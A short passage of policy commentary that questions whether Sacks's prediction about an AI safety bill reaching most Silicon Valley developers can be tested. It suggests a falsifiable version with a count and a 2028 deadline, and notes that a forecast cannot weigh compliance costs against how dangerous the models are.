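Sacks predicts that the bill will *eventually* reach most of Silicon Valley, but he gives no date or number, so a count can't prove him wrong. A testable version would say how many developers below a stated revenue will be covered by the end of 2028. Even then, a forecast couldn't settle whether the added safety is worth the cost to those companies, because it doesn't measure the cost of compliance or how dangerous the models are.
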